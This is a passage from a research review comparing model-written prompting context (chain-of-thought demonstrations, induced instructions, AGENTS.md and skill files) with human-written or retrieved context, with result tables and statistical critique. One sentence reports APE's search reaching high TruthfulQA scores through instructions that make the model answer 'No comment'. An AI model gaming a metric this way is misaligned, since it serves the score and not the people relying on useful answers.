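| Auto-CoT | 80.8% | 65.7% | 87.8% | 79.2% |
| ECHO, one round | 81.5% | 68.6% | 91.5% | 80.9% |
| ECHO, four rounds, extra demonstrations | 83.1% | 70.5% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

Jin and Lu's main result is a gain of 2.8 points over Auto-CoT with four rounds. But they chose four after comparing different numbers of rounds on these same benchmarks, which inflates the result. The gain of 1.7 points with one round, their default setting, is a fairer estimate. In these experiments, Auto-CoT no longer matches human-written demonstrations.

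With Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, ECHO averaged 74.0%, Auto-CoT 71.7% and human-written demonstrations 74.8%. The human-written demonstrations lead because of Coin Flip, where they scored 97.0% and ECHO scored 73.8%. They use the shortcut of counting the flips and checking whether the number is even, while the model's own rationales follow the coin through every flip. Without Coin Flip, ECHO would lead by 74.0% to 72.3%.

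A common pattern is useful only if the questions share one. When Jin and Lu combined 500 questions from GSM8K and 500 from StrategyQA into one dataset, ECHO's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Jin and Lu also repeated the similarity test on arithmetic tasks, with eight demonstrations taken from different clusters, at random, or all from the test question's own cluster. They conclude that ECHO, unlike Auto-CoT, improved as the demonstrations became more alike. However, they report that ECHO with one round did best with random demonstrations, and they warn that even two rounds may be too many when the demonstrations are very similar.

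Still, this does not really contradict Zhang and colleagues. Similarity did not help in Jin and Lu's test either when the answers were not rewritten. Auto-CoT's answers come from separate zero-shot calls, so the model can make the same mistake on every neighbour. ECHO answers each question again with the others in the prompt, and if some of those are right, they can help the model correct the rest. The comparison also uses a looser kind of similarity, since a question from the same cluster needn't be among the eight nearest. GPT-3.5-turbo also makes somewhat fewer mistakes, solving 84.2% of MultiArith zero-shot against 78.7% for text-davinci-002.

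The most plausible reading of both papers is that similar demonstrations help when most of their answers are right and hurt when most are wrong. One could check this directly by counting the correct answers in the same-cluster demonstrations before and after rewriting.

Jin and Lu favour a different explanation, that the demonstrations' shared pattern matters more than whether each answer is right. Their evidence is that ECHO beat the human-written demonstrations on AQUA, even though two of its four demonstrations were wrong and the human-written ones were all correct. But ECHO's best score there is 59.1% against 56.7%, a difference of six questions.

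### Tests on newer models

On GSM8K with GPT-4o, Jin and Lu found almost no difference between methods. ECHO scored 92.4%, zero-shot chain of thought 92.3%, Auto-CoT 91.9% and human-written demonstrations 90.9%.

A method similar to ECHO did much better on some other models. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, first have the model answer a set of questions zero-shot. In each later round, the model answers every question again, with other randomly drawn questions and their latest answers as demonstrations. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.8%, compared with 55.7% when it was given labelled examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 89.9% it reached with labelled examples.

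The 39-point gain that Gadetsky and colleagues report on school word problems probably doesn't come entirely from better reasoning. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that common grading scripts for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer, so they mark many correct zero-shot answers as wrong. Demonstrations correct the format, which makes the reasoning appear to improve. This may explain at least part of the 39-point gain.

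With the grading corrected, Cheng and colleagues gave recent Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models eight labelled examples from GSM8K or MATH, chosen for similarity, for diversity or at random. Most of the time, none of these selection methods did better than zero-shot prompting. Older and very small models, such as Llama-2-7B, still gained from the examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B. A wrong demonstration would presumably do little harm to such a model either, but only because the model makes so little use of demonstrations.

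Models trained for long reasoning can do worse when shown similar examples, even good ones. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrieved questions similar to each test question, with detailed solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They tested Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one such demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models often treated the test question as the same problem as the demonstration and copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the idea of two groups that each add up to 18, although the test question was about divisibility by 22. Wang and colleagues compared similar demonstrations only with no demonstrations, so some of the loss may come from long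 demonstrations of any kind.

Here the solution in the demonstration is correct but belongs to another question, unlike in the failure Zhang and colleagues found. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) isolates this effect by altering MATH problems and giving the original, with its correct solution, as the only demonstration. With the demonstration, large closed models solved 24–40% of the harder altered problems they had missed without it, but they made new errors about as often on problems they had previously solved. Most models improved by less than 5% overall. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a geometry question where the example with the most similar wording led the model to the wrong method, while a less similar example with the same structure led it to the right one.

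The best recent evidence on choosing demonstrations by similarity without checking their answers comes from agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. Many agents store their past runs and retrieve those most similar to a new task as demonstrations. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. As the memory grows, the retrieved runs become more similar to the new task, and the agent's output becomes more similar to the outputs in those runs.

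| Runs in memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting set | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every run added | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Only correct runs added | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Adding every run made two of the three agents clearly worse than adding none, while adding only correct runs improved all three. The third agent, which classifies network attacks, changed little either way.

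*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) used customer-service tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson known to be false, and measured the effect of removing that lesson from the prompt. The rate of the corresponding error fell from 50% to 30%, and the success rate rose from 40% to 55%, across 60 runs each.

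## Writing task instructions

An instruction can be much shorter than a set of demonstrations. The first methods for writing instructions used labelled examples, because the model had to work out the task from them.

### Instruction induction

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) showed a model five inputs with their correct outputs and had it guess the instruction behind them. Their prompt begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs." It then adds that the friend wrote an output for each one, lists the pairs, and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. In one pair, the input is "As soon as you can" and the output is "At your earliest convenience". A good completion is "translate the inputs into more formal language".

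They used 24 short tasks, such as making nouns plural, finding rhymes, adding two numbers and translating single words. They graded each instruction by its execution accuracy, which is how well a model did on 100 new inputs when given the instruction without the five pairs.

InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, wrote instructions with an average execution accuracy of 43.6. Human-written instructions scored 66.4, so InstructGPT reached 65.7% of human performance. The original GPT-3 scored 6.5, or 9.8% of human performance. It often continued the story in the prompt instead of writing an instruction, with completions like "The friend's output was:". Smaller models scored below 10 with or without training to follow instructions, so in 2022 the ability seemed to require both that training and a large model.

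Execution accuracy also depends on the model that follows the instruction, which was InstructGPT in every case. Honovich and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured InstructGPT's own instructions. An instruction that contains a mistake can still score well. For plurals, InstructGPT wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word". This is wrong for "child", but a model that follows it loosely may still answer "children".

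Examples can also fit more than one instruction. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing a T or to list the words with three letters. Five input-output pairs were usually enough to resolve the ambiguity in these tasks.

### APE: many candidates and a score

Instruction induction uses whatever the model writes first. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, has the model write many instructions and tests them:

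1. Show the model some labelled pairs and have it propose instructions, 50 by default.
2. Try each instruction on a random sample of labelled pairs and compute its score, normally the share of correct answers.
3. Drop the instructions with low scores and test the others on more pairs.
4. Return the instruction with the highest score.

In symbols, APE looks for

i* = argmax over i of E[ f(i, q, a) ]

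where i is an instruction, (q, a) is a labelled pair, and f is 1 if the model answers q correctly with the instruction i and 0 otherwise. An optional extra step has the model write variations of the best candidates, but this helped only a little, so Zhou and colleagues left it out by default.

On each of the same 24 tasks, also with InstructGPT, APE did better than instruction induction and at least as well as human-written instructions. Its interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human-written instructions. The comparison somewhat favors APE, because it chose the best of 50 candidates by their accuracy, while the human-written instructions had only passed a check that they described the task correctly.

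Zhou and colleagues also used APE to improve on "Let's think step by step". They collected rationales that InstructGPT had written with that phrase, removed those with wrong answers, and searched for an opening that made the remaining rationales most probable. The best was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". With it, InstructGPT scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, which is 3.3 and 2.3 points more than with the original phrase. Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

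The search optimizes the score, which doesn't always measure what people want. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, some of APE's instructions achieved very high truthfulness by getting the model to answer "No comment".

### A plan for one question

The two instruction procedures in Auto-ICL need no labels. When only the test question is available, Yang and colleagues prompt the model with "Generate a plan to solve this question:", followed by the question. A second prompt contains the model's plan, the question, and a request to solve the question step by step based on the plan.

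In one GSM8K problem, Luke builds a sandcastle with four levels. Each level has half the area of the one below, the top level has an area of 16 square feet, and the question asks for the average. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote this plan (slightly shortened):

1. Determine the area of the bottom level.
2. Use the halving rule to find the area of each level.
3. Add up the four areas.
4. Divide the total by the number of levels.

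With the plan in the prompt, the model started from the top and doubled the area each time, getting 16, 32, 64 and 128. The total is 240 and the average is 60, which is correct.

The plan leaves out the hardest part. Luke knows the area of the top level, so he has to work downwards by doubling, but step 1 mentions the bottom level without saying how to find its area. The model worked out the method in the second call. A plan like this mainly divides the problem into parts, and the model can write one without doing any arithmetic.

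Other plans go much further. In one story, Ava leaves a room and Lily then moves the asparagus from the bathtub to the pantry. The question is where Ava will look for it. The plan that the model wrote explains that Ava didn't see the move, and its last step gives the answer, the bathtub. This is really a chain of thought in the form of a plan, and the second call only needs to copy the result. (Some plans also contain mistakes, which the second call may follow.)

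### One instruction for a whole dataset

If unlabelled questions are available, Auto-ICL can have the model write a single instruction for all of them. The model first answers five random questions, prompted with "Let's think step by step" as in Auto-CoT. The next prompt contains the five questions with their rationales and ends with a request that includes the words "we wish to have a general chain of thought for all questions".

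For GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo condensed rationales about stolen bananas, stickers and a piggy bank into six steps, here slightly shortened:

1. Read the problem and identify what it gives and what it asks for.
2. Determine which operations it needs.
3. Set up one or more equations for the unknown.
4. Solve them.
5. Check that the answer makes sense.
6. Convert units or simplify if necessary.

These steps would fit almost any word problem, because GSM8K questions have little else in common. The Coin Flip instruction is much more specific. It tells the model to start with the coin's initial state, reverse it for each person who flips the coin, and leave it unchanged for everyone else. One procedure solves every question in that dataset, so the model can put the whole method into the instruction.

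The instruction takes six calls to write and is then used for the entire dataset. APE needs far more calls, since trying 50 candidates on just ten questions each takes 500. APE's default score only requires checking the answers. Yang and colleagues also object that APE needs access to the model's token probabilities, but that applies to another score that Zhou and colleagues tried.

Yang and colleagues recommend using the general instruction alone when a dataset is available. Without one, they have the model condense its five self-written examples into an instruction, then put both the examples and the instruction in the prompt. They base these choices on average accuracy across their ten datasets.

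### Four instructions for the same algebra problems

Yang and colleagues compared the instructions that different methods produced for AQUA, the multiple-choice algebra set.

| Method | Material for writing it | Resulting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction induction | Questions with correct answers | "not provided." |
| APE | Questions with correct answers | A single problem: find the sum of three consecutive integers whose product equals 727 + 728 + 729; the answer is 39 |
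| Auto-ICL, dataset questions | Questions with model-written rationales | Identify what is given and what to find, make a plan, carry it out, check the answer |
| Auto-ICL, test question only | Model-written questions and rationales | Identify what is given and what to find, set up equations, solve them |

The answer in APE's instruction is right, since 727 + 728 + 729 = 2,184 = 12 × 13 × 14, and 12 + 13 + 14 = 39. But the instruction doesn't show how to reach that answer, and it doesn't help with a problem about trains. Auto-ICL's instructions are vague, but they do apply to other questions.

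The difference probably comes more from the tasks and examples than from the methods. Honovich and colleagues designed instruction induction for tasks that the inputs don't reveal. For example, the pair "cat" and "cats" shows that the task is to form the plural, which "cat" alone doesn't show. An algebra problem already states what to find, and its answer doesn't show how to find it. Auto-ICL's prompt includes worked rationales, so there is a method to summarize.

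The comparison may also be unfair to APE. For Coin Flip, the instruction that Yang and colleagues attribute to APE includes the claim that the output should be "no" for all questions. Scoring instructions on a fair sample of labelled examples should have eliminated this one. They mention only a fixed template for writing instructions when they describe the baseline, so they may have left out the scoring, which is the main part of APE.

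An instruction that reads well isn't necessarily more useful. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 52.5% on AQUA with the instruction "not provided." and 37.4% with "Let's think step by step". The gain can't come from the content of the instruction, so other wording in the prompt may be responsible. Yang and colleagues list two scores for their own dataset-based instruction, 52.5% and 60.8%, and the lower one is the same as the score for "not provided."

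### Tutorials before examples

When Yasunaga and colleagues use analogical prompting for programming problems, they ask the model to name the core algorithms, write a tutorial about them, give three example problems with solutions, and solve the original problem.

One of these problems is to find the earliest place to split a list of ones and twos so that both parts have the same product. GPT-3.5-turbo named the prefix product algorithm, which keeps a running product while going through the list. It explained the algorithm in a tutorial, wrote three problems about products of parts of lists, and then solved the original with running products. Without the tutorial, it tended to write examples about palindromes, which also involve comparing two parts of a sequence but need a different method.

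The tutorial comes first because the model is more likely to write examples that use an algorithm it has already named. Yasunaga and colleagues add that a general explanation keeps the model from relying too much on the details of particular examples.

The experiment used 50 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, all chosen from 2023 to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. The table shows how often a program passed all tests on a single attempt, and how often at least one of ten attempts did.

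| Prompt | GPT-3.5, one attempt | GPT-3.5, ten | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8% | 24% | 16% | 30% |
| "Think step by step" | 9% | 27% | 16% | 29% |
| Three human-written examples | 11% | 27% | 17% | 31% |
| Self-written examples | 13% | 25% | 17% | 32% |
| Tutorial and self-written examples | 15% | 29% | 19% | 37% |

The tutorial has the best score in every column, but the differences are tiny, since two percentage points correspond to one problem out of 50. Putting the tutorial after the examples lowered GPT-3.5's score from 15% to 14%, or by half a problem on average over two runs. These scores are weak evidence for putting the tutorial first, though the palindrome example gives a plausible reason to do so. Tutorials helped less on GSM8K and BIG-Bench, which Yasunaga and colleagues attribute to the tasks being simpler.

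### Repository files for coding agents

By 2026, self-written instructions were common in work with agents. Many software projects contain a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads into its prompt at the start of a session. The file typically describes how the code is organized, which tools to use and how to run the tests. Several coding agents have a command that makes the model explore the project and write this file itself.

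Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects (SWE-bench Lite) and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had committed such a file. Each agent worked without a file, with one that its own model had written, and, on the new tasks, with the developers' file. Automated tests then checked the resulting code. These are the success rates on the 138 new tasks:

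| Model | No file | Model-written | Developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, model-written files lowered the success rate by about 2 points on the new tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.37 and 0.87). Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, which isn't significant either, but they did significantly better than model-written files, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). The clearest effect of model-written files was to raise cost, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

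The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from GPT-5.2's files, the cost per new task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, and accuracy hardly changed.

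Most model-written instruction files include an overview of the code, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

The model-written files probably failed to help because they mostly repeat existing documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation after the model had written its file. Without that documentation, the model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

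All the tasks were in Python, which the models know well, and the tests measured only whether the code worked. A context file may still be useful for conventions that tests don't check. The effect on cost may also vary, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study that reported efficiency gains from such files.

### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference documents. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the main file, SKILL.md, if the skill looks useful.

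In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of skills on 87 tasks from areas such as science, finance and cybersecurity. Contributors had to supply skills that contained general expertise for a class of problems but did not contain the solution to the task. These human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of models and agent software.

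They also tested self-written skills for three of the combinations. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's skill-writing guide. The prompt included the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." In a second session, a fresh agent received the task and the new skills but none of the first agent's reasoning.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
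|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points. To find out why, Li, Liu and colleagues read through a small number of runs with especially large differences, and found four patterns:

- **The agent never opened the skills.** This happened in 10 of 12 runs they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI.
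- **Writing the skill used up the run.** With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. In one case, the first agent had already produced a correct 3D file, but only in a temporary folder, and the trial ended while it was still writing the skill.
- **The skill contained a confident mistake.** One skill for computing an object's mass included a conversion from millimetres that the task didn't need. The second agent ran the script without questioning it, and the result was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-curated skill specifically warned against this conversion.
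- **The skill gave away the answer.** In the clearest success, the first agent had listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing. That helped with this task but wouldn't help with another.

These patterns only partly explain the loss. Leaving a skill unopened explains why a score didn't rise, but that alone can't explain why it fell below the score without skills. Most of the examined Codex and Gemini runs ignored their skills, yet there was a drop of about 11 points for those two agents, of which missing runs could account for at most 3. The mass example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the benchmark's developers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

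*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller loss from an earlier version of SkillsBench, in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points, while curated ones raised it by 16.2. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up, but self-written skills did not help on average in either version.

*SkillGenBench* (2026) raises a different objection, that the agent in SkillsBench writes a skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can write skills for later, unseen tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that even curated skills helped substantially less when the agent had to decide which ones to load, and less still when the folder also contained irrelevant skills.

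### Revising skills after trial runs

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills without trying them out. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, add trial runs and revisions, much as APE adds a score to instruction induction:

1. An agent attempts the task with the current skill, and an automatic check scores the result.
2. A second agent reads the record of the attempt, looks for the cause of any failure, and writes one or two revised skills.
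3. The first agent tries the revised skills. A separate reviewer rejects any that it never opened or that make no real change.
4. The second agent chooses which version to continue from, or stops. It can write at most four revisions per skill.

The second agent's procedure is also a skill, and the system improves it in the same way. Tao and colleagues tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model.

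| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without trial runs | 42.9% |
| Self-written with Anthropic's skill-writing guide | 48.0% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Revised after trial runs, original procedure | 55.9% |
| Revised after trial runs, improved procedure | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement came from trial runs. Even with the original procedure, the revised skills did about as well as the human-curated ones, while skills written without trial runs gave about the same results as no skills. Here too, the method needs a way to check results automatically, which many real tasks don't have. It also uses a lot of compute, about 8.7 million input tokens per skill.

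The improved procedure did much better than the human-curated skills in software engineering, media production and mathematics. The curated skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%), natural science (67.1% to 57.1%) and finance (37.8% to 26.7%), although each of these three areas has only 7 to 14 tasks. A model can discover from a failed attempt that a script is broken, but it may not gain the specialist knowledge it lacks.

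## Generated against retrieved context on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks

Most experiments test only one source of questions, so they can't show whether a model writes better context from the test question alone or from a few dataset questions. Yang and colleagues tested both conditions, which they call generating and retrieving, on ten datasets with the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 (an OpenAI model from March 2023).

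- In the generating condition, the model has only the test question (r = q) and writes new context for each one.
- In the retrieving condition, the model has five random questions from the dataset without their answers (r = {q₁, …, q₅}). It writes the context once and reuses it for the whole dataset.

In both conditions they tested demonstrations with rationales, an instruction, and the two together.

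Four of the datasets have not appeared earlier in this report. In ToMi-1, the model reads a short story in which somebody moves an object, then predicts where another character will look for it. In ToMi-2, it predicts where one character thinks another will look. In Cycle Letters, it unscrambles a word, and in Shuffled Objects, it tracks three people as they swap partners or belongings. The next table gives the accuracies in percent, with zero-shot chain of thought ("Let's think step by step") for comparison.

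| Dataset | Zero-shot, phrase only | Generating: demonstrations | Generating: instruction | Generating: both | Retrieving: demonstrations | Retrieving: instruction | Retrieving: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.4 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| AQUA | 37.4 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.9 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 76.5 |
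| SocialIQA | 69.5 | 56.3 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 47.5 |
| ToMi-1 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| ToMi-2 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 47.6 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| Coin Flip | 81.2 | 63.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.5 |
| Last Letters | 80.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Cycle Letters | 64.0 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 72.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | 62.1 | 50.5 | 44.8 | 58.1 | 51.0 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
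| Average | 62.3 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 68.1 |

### What the averages hide

The best average is 68.1% for generating, with demonstrations plus an instruction, and 73.4% for retrieving, with an instruction alone. Yang and colleagues compare these with 63.9% for zero-shot chain of thought, not the 62.3% in the table. For the baselines they averaged four category averages (arithmetic, symbolic, Theory of Mind, others), but for their own methods they averaged the ten datasets. This slip understates the gains of their own methods, which are 5.8 and 11.1 points rather than 4.2 and 9.5 when every method uses the ten-dataset average. Generated demonstrations alone score slightly below the 63.9% baseline but slightly above the 62.3% one.

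Retrieved context scores 5.3 points higher than generated context on average, but almost all of that gap comes from ToMi-2. On that dataset, the instruction written from dataset questions scored 71.0%, and the generated demonstrations with an instruction scored 20.1%. Without ToMi-2, the averages are 73.7% for retrieved context and 73.4% for generated context. This is weak evidence for the general conclusion that dataset questions lead to better context.

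Both winners also had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues picked the best of three kinds of context using the same test questions on which they report results.

### How much of this could be chance

Each score comes from 200 random questions, minus any for which the model's API returned an invalid response. If the true accuracy is p and the number of questions is n, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

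At 75% accuracy on a sample of 200, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from 69% to 81%.

The difference between two methods' scores includes the error in both. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores near 75% has a margin of about 8.5 points either way. The margin is smaller if both methods answer the same questions, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are m such questions out of n and the two methods are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is roughly √m / n.

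Li and colleagues report that on GSM8K, prompts with SEC's self-written examples and prompts with human-written ones led to opposite results on about 22% of the questions. At that rate, m would be 44 out of 200, which gives a margin of about 6.5 points. Most differences of five or six points in the table could therefore be due to the choice of questions.

Averages over all ten datasets are more precise, with a standard error of about one point each, so the overall gains over zero-shot chain of thought are probably real for this model and these datasets. But the gains are uneven. Generated demonstrations with an instruction gained more than ten points on ToMi-1, Coin Flip, AQUA and GSM8K, and the retrieving instruction did so on ToMi-2, Coin Flip, AQUA and GSM8K. On each method's other six datasets, the differences are mostly small enough to be noise.

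The formula omits another source of error in the retrieval scores. Each score depends on a single draw of five questions, and Yang and colleagues give no results for other draws. When generating, the model writes new context for every test question, so the effects of good and bad examples average out.

### Arithmetic

In their summary, Yang and colleagues report the same arithmetic score, 75.3%, for generated and retrieved demonstrations. This looks like a copying error, because the retrieval scores on the three arithmetic datasets, and also on Cycle Letters and Shuffled Objects, are the generation scores rounded to whole numbers. Their baselines also include Auto-CoT, which is the same method as retrieving demonstrations, but with different scores.

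| Dataset | Generated demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations | The same method, listed as Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.5% |
| AQUA | 58.3% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.5% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| Cycle Letters | 65.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| Shuffled Objects | 50.5% | 51.0% | 57.5% |

If the last column is right, retrieved demonstrations average 76.5% in arithmetic and 68.9% overall. They would then lead generated ones by 1.2 points in arithmetic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether or not the column is right, the experiment doesn't show that one source of questions is better for arithmetic demonstrations.

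Two other arithmetic scores are uncertain. Yang and colleagues report 60.8% on AQUA for generated context in their comparison with baselines, but they report the same score for retrieved context in their comparison across models. Neither condition reaches 60.8% in their results for each kind of context. On GSM8K, they report 70.6% for generated demonstrations with an instruction in one place and 78.0% in two others.

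These discrepancies matter for the claim that self-written context beats human-written context. Much of the evidence for that claim is a comparison with ordinary few-shot prompting, which averaged 48.3%. The prompts had five labelled examples with answers but no reasoning, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of chain of thought. On Last Letters, for instance, few-shot prompting scored 7.9%, while the phrase alone scored 80.0%. For AQUA and GSM8K, Yang and colleagues also tested five human-written demonstrations with rationales, which is a fairer baseline.

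| Context for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 | AQUA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 37.4% | 56.9% |
| Five labelled examples, answers only | 31.1% | 23.1% |
| Five human-written demonstrations with rationales | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Generated demonstrations | 58.3% | 74.5% |
| Generated demonstrations and instruction | 48.5% or 52.5% | 70.6% or 78.0% |
| Instruction from dataset questions | 52.5% or 60.8% | 79.0% |

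The self-written demonstrations perform about as well as this baseline. The instruction from dataset questions scores 6 points higher than the baseline on GSM8K, which is about the margin of error, and either higher or lower on AQUA, depending on which score is correct. Generated demonstrations with an instruction, which Yang and colleagues recommend when there is no dataset, do worse than the baseline on AQUA whichever score is correct.

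The gains over zero-shot chain of thought also depend on an unusually low baseline. GPT-3.5 scored 56.9% on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but 73.4% in those by Li and colleagues and 75.8% in those by Yasunaga and colleagues. They may have used different versions of the model, but differences in how they extracted answers could also explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues also ran Yasunaga and colleagues' prompt for writing examples and got 66.0% on GSM8K, while Yasunaga and colleagues report 77.8%. Scores from different papers are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same method and nominally the same model.

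Within their own experiments, Li and colleagues compared SEC with human-written examples, using five examples for GSM8K and ARC and four for MATH.

| Context | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | MATH, GPT-3.5 | ARC, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4 | MATH, GPT-4 | ARC, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.4% | 16.6% | 80.1% | 68.3% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 73.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 32.6% | 90.2% |
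| Human-written, answers only | 57.1% | 20.3% | 86.5% | 91.5% | 31.2% | 94.4% |
| SEC, answers only | 65.4% | 18.1% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Human-written, with rationales | 77.4% | 31.2% | 87.9% | 92.0% | 42.3% | 95.1% |
| SEC, with rationales | 77.0% | 33.5% | 86.9% | 92.1% | 41.9% | 96.2% |

SEC's largest lead over human-written examples is 8.3 points, on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 and examples that give only answers. But the 57.1% score for human-written examples comes from OpenAI's report, so the prompts and grading methods may differ. When the examples include rationales, SEC and human-written examples score within 2.3 points of each other.

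That largest difference is on MATH with GPT-3.5, where the human-written examples did slightly worse than the phrase alone. Li and colleagues attribute SEC's advantage to examples that fit the individual problem, whereas the same four human-written examples are used for algebra, geometry and every other subject. In their breakdown by six subjects, SEC did better in all but geometry.

They also ran Auto-CoT, which allows a second comparison of generated questions with questions from a dataset. With GPT-3.5, Auto-CoT scored 77.5% on GSM8K and 87.8% on ARC, against 77.0% and 86.9% for SEC. The GSM8K difference is within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points even on the full test set. Human-written, retrieved and generated questions all led to about the same accuracy.

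The two prompts are equally accurate, but the model solves partly different problems with each. On GSM8K, it failed with both prompts on 11.8% of the questions, so always picking the right answer when either prompt produced it would raise accuracy from 77% to about 88%. Li and colleagues conclude that each kind of example has its own areas of expertise. To show this, they would also need to know how often the results differ between two sets of human-written examples, which could well be almost as often.

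Analogical prompting gives similar results. The labelled examples here are the same five problems from the training set, with solutions, for every test question.

| Context | GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K, PaLM 2 | MATH, GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.0% | 60.8% | 33.0% | 27.1% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 75.8% | 78.2% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Five labelled examples with rationales | 76.7% | 80.7% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
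| Self-written examples | 77.8% | 81.7% | 37.3% | 34.8% |

Self-written examples score highest in every column, but they lead labelled ones by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. Yasunaga and colleagues report a bigger lead with text-davinci-003, 61.0% to 54.0% on GSM8K, but their prompt also included a demonstration of how to write examples. Labelled examples retrieved by similarity narrowed the gap for that model and beat self-written ones for weaker models.

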